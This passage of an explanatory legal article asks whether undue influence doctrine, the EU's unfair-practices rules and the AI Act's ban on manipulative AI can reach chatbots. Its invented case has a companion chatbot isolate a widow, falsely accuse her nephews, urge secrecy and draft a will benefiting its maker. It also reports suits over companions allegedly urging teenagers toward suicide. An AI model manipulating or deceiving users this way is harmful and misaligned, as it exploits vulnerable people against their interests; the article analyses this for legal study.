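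The statute coexists with older definitions. *50 State Undue Influence Project* quotes *Rice v. Clark* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court described undue influence over a will as pressure that amounts in effect to coercion. This is close to the English test, but California courts, unlike English courts, will presume undue influence if a person in a confidential relationship with the will's maker took an active part in preparing the will and benefits unduly from it.

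Social workers who investigate the abuse of older people also use the four factors. Quinn and other researchers turned them into the California Undue Influence Screening Tool, a short form on which an investigator records observations under each factor. They developed it through focus groups and a pilot with investigators. This is evidence that investigators find the form usable, but not that two investigators would complete it the same way for the same case, or that the result would match what had happened.

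Investigators also receive training. APSWI's *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual* (2023) is part of a national curriculum reviewed by specialists in elder abuse, but that review doesn't measure how accurately investigators identify undue influence either. Measuring that would require giving many investigators the same case files, with known outcomes, and comparing their answers. Investigators may well disagree often, since the students who labelled film dialogues for manipulation often disagreed about the same text.

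### Consumers and manipulative AI in the European Union

In European consumer law, a business exerts undue influence when it exploits a position of power over a customer to apply pressure, even without threats. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the pressure must significantly limit the customer's ability to make an informed decision.

A sales practice at the telecoms company Orange Polska tested the limits of this definition. Customers ordered a contract by phone or online, and a courier brought it to their home and waited for them to sign it. Poland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this was an aggressive practice (Beinsured, *Court of Justice of the EU will deal with concluding distance contracts*).

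The court ruled in June 2019 that having customers sign a contract during a courier's visit wasn't aggressive in itself. Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice in contracts* reports that the judges gave decisive weight to whether customers could read the terms before the visit. What the courier said could still make the practice aggressive. Vogel & Vogel (2019) give the example of a courier who makes the customer uncomfortable by warning that any delay will mean worse terms. The judgment also mentions a courier who says that a refusal to sign could lead to a bad evaluation from the courier's employer. That would be an appeal to guilt, one of the tactics that automated detectors look for. A camera that recorded only the signature could not distinguish these visits from acceptable ones.

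Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four conditions are met. The techniques must materially distort a person's behavior, appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

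The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. According to the European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, a company can therefore break the rule without intending to manipulate anybody, for instance if its system learned manipulative techniques in training. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the rule if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. One of their examples of deception is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to scam someone.

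Article 5(1)(a) requires a regulator to do all the hard parts of monitoring, which are identifying the technique, showing that it affected a decision and establishing what the person would otherwise have done. An experiment with a control group could establish what users would otherwise have done on average, but not what one user would have done. The regulator can at least act before harm happens, because the article covers harm that is "reasonably likely".

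### A lonely user, a chatbot and a new will

An invented case shows how the tests differ. Margaret is 78, widowed and housebound, and her will leaves everything to her two nephews. She starts talking to Robin, a companion chatbot, for several hours a day. In the first week, Robin agrees with her that her nephews neglect her. In the second, it tells her, without evidence, that they are only waiting to inherit her house. It also mentions a foundation, controlled by Robin's maker, that provides chatbots to lonely people.

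In the third week, Robin drafts a will for her that leaves her £400,000 house to the foundation. It tells her she doesn't need a solicitor and suggests keeping the change secret to avoid a row. She signs the will in front of two neighbors and dies a year later. Nobody at the company told Robin to discuss wills, and nobody there read the conversation.

| Test | What fits | What is missing or doubtful | Probable result |
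|---|---|---|---|
| English law, will | Frailty, secrecy, a sudden change | Coercion | The will stands |
| English law, if she had given the house away while alive | Trust, a very large gift | Whether trusting Robin means trusting the company | The company may have to justify the gift |
| *Odorizzi* | No independent adviser | Haste, unusual time or place, several persuaders | Weak case |
| California's four factors | Isolation, affection, secrecy, an unfair result | Robin's authority, whether it overcame her free will | Stronger case, but uncertain |
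| AI Act | Effect on her decision, financial harm | Proof of a manipulative technique | A possible fine, but the will is unaffected |

English law applies different rules to lifetime gifts and wills. If Margaret gives the house away in her lifetime, the size of the gift and her trust in Robin might be enough to require an explanation. If she leaves it in a will, her nephews have to prove that Robin coerced her. Robin made no threats, and Margaret could have closed the app at any time. A nineteenth-century judge accepted that just talking to a very weak person could amount to coercion, but Margaret looked forward to her conversations with Robin.

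The nephews could also allege fraudulent calumny, which means turning someone against a relative with false accusations. Judge Hodge explained in *Rea* that the accuser must know the accusation is false or not care whether it is true. Robin's claim about the nephews had no basis, but a court would have to decide whether a language model can know or care about anything, or whether the company's state of mind matters instead.

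*Odorizzi* fits badly because Robin didn't rush Margaret. It told her that she didn't need a solicitor, while the school officials told Odorizzi that he had no time to consult a lawyer. California's statutory factors fit better because they include affection and secrecy. Robin isn't a lawyer or a carer, but drafting a will might give it the apparent authority of an expert.

Suppose Robin suggests an unconnected cat shelter instead of the foundation. The case becomes weaker under most of the tests, although Margaret's experience is almost the same. The company gains nothing, so California's presumption for wills doesn't apply to it. The shelter gains a house but never spoke to her. The AI Act could still apply, because it doesn't require the company to benefit. This version may be more realistic, because the distorted beliefs in the study of Claude conversations came mostly from a chatbot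 confirming what users already suspected, with no hidden aim.

No bank or solicitor had to speak to Margaret before she signed. A rule like the one in *Etridge* could require the company to refer her to an independent adviser just because it had drafted her will. The company wouldn't have to decide whether Robin had manipulated her. It would refer many people who needed no help, as banks do, and Margaret might still choose the foundation after hearing the advice.

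### Who is the influencer?

*The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions* (Paterson and Bant, 2026) points out that courts have generally applied undue influence to relations between humans. An AI isn't sentient and pursues purposes that people define. The article explores whether and how the doctrine can apply to AI services, according to the University of Melbourne's *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*.

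Courts could get around this problem by treating the chatbot's conduct as the company's. *The Phantom Agent* argues that legal intent has never depended only on what is in someone's mind, and that courts routinely infer it or attribute it to somebody else. On this view, courts can hold identifiable people or companies responsible for what an AI does, much as they hold an employer responsible for an employee. That would give Margaret's nephews someone to sue, but they would still have to prove coercion.

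The relationship of trust may be easier to establish. Fiduciary duties are the strict duties of loyalty that people such as trustees and lawyers owe to those who depend on them. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that earlier attempts to impose these duties on digital platforms failed because people don't delegate decisions to a platform or depend on it in the necessary way. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages that kind of trust. A company that advertises its chatbot as a friend who always looks after the user would find it awkward to argue later that no user should have relied on it.

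Most current lawsuits rely on other legal claims. Browning (2026) describes wrongful-death cases in several US states against companies whose AI companions allegedly urged teenagers to kill themselves. Plaintiffs typically claim that the product was defectively designed, that the company failed to warn users, or that it negligently left out reasonable safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Courts can decide these claims without deciding whether software can hold a position of trust. Plaintiffs who win may receive compensation, but a finding that Robin was a defective product wouldn't by itself restore Margaret's old will.

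Anna Rea's sons had no record of what their mother and sister said at home. Margaret's nephews could be better placed, because Robin's maker may have kept every message. Cozen O'Connor's *A Caution About Using AI Tools During Estate Planning* describes a case in which a US court let the government obtain material that a client had produced with an AI tool, even though he had later given it to his lawyers. But without a solicitor, there would be no independent notes of what Margaret wanted. Cole Schotz's *The Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence to Draft Wills and Testamentary Devices* warns that people who draft wills with AI can lose this evidence of their mental capacity and freedom from undue influence.

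The transcript would show exactly what Robin said about the nephews and the solicitor. It would be weaker evidence of whether Margaret agreed because Robin had worn her down or because she had long resented her nephews and was glad someone finally took her side.

Some persuasion produces nothing for a court to set aside. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* describes a hypothetical AI companion that gradually reinforces one ideology until the user's political views become more intolerant. It finds significant gaps in UK law for this and three other situations. Undue influence wouldn't cover this case, because the user hasn't signed a contract, made a gift or changed a will.
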